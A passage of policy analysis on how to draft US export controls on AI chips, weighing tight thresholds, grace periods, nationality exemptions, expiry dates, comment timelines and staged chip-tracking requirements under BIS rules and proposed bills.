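Careful drafting can limit the harm from a mistake without delaying a rule. A narrow threshold, such as the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, keeps small customers out of the licensing system and gives BIS fewer applications to read. But buyers can see exactly where the limit is and stay just below it, much as Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 to fall just below earlier limits. A hurried agency should usually accept that risk at first, because it can more easily send a letter to stop a particular evasion than win back customers it has driven away by mistake.

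Grace periods weaken controls least when buyers cannot use them to stock up. WilmerHale notes that the November rule gave shipments already on their way when it was published 30 days to arrive. A Chinese buyer could not take advantage of this grace period by placing a new order. Dutch equipment controls were much looser, because ASML could keep shipping some newly restricted machines for months.

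Customers can't store rented computing power as they can machines. During the 90-day grace period that BIS gave existing data center contracts, Tencent could train more models and keep their weights, but it would have no chips once the contract ended. A government can therefore allow a longer grace period for rentals than for machines.

Exempting American companies in Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries also saves time, because a company's headquarters is much easier to check than the loyalties of thousands of users. But an exemption by nationality can miss smugglers with American addresses, such as Alan Hao Hsu in Houston. It also gives Malaysian cloud companies a reason to try Huawei's chips. Exempting any company that passes the same security audit would be fairer to allies, though BIS would need staff to review the audits.

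An expiry date limits how long an error can last. If the hypothetical worldwide rule lapsed after four months, its expected cost would be at most 0.3 × $400 million × 4, or $480 million, so it would pass the test. BIS would then have to finish in four months a consultation it had expected to take six. It would also have to let the rule lapse if it was still wrong, and an agency that believed in the rule might be reluctant to do that.

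Expiry dates work less well for legal protections that companies rely on than for restrictions on what they sell. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about hacking, and if that protection lapses, their lawyers may tell them to stop sharing warnings. Congress gave the act a ten-year limit, let it lapse for about six weeks during the 2025 government shutdown and has now extended it only to December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want it to run through 2035.

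The AI OVERWATCH Act would extend the ban on the best chips for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). That would give Congress or Commerce a fixed period to reconsider the thresholds, but Chinese buyers could wait for it to end.

Collecting comments after a rule takes effect is useful only if BIS has time to act on them. Comments on the November rule close on January 19, and data centers with existing contracts need licenses by February 17. That gives BIS 29 days to read the comments, decide whether operators must count separate Chinese customers together, and tell the operators. BIS has put off considering the comments on the affiliates rule, which is not encouraging. It could answer the most urgent questions in December, before the comment period ends.

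A staged law can postpone the riskiest requirements until they have been tested. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that did not cover consumer hardware and deferred measures such as remotely slowing chips until after a feasibility study. CSIS warned that a badly calibrated law could still weaken the trust that helps American companies sell chips abroad.

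Foster's plans have followed a similar order, whether or not he intended it. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for keeping unlicensed chips from starting up. The current bill would let Commerce find a smuggled chip but not disable it. He plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its license before it connects.

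Tracking is the safer requirement to impose first, because a mistaken failure of a location check leads BIS to investigate a legitimate data center, while a mistaken failure of a license check could leave a hospital in Norway without its computers. Commerce could use the first year of location reports to measure how often honest customers' chips fail to respond, and Congress could then use that rate to decide whether to let a failed check turn a chip off.
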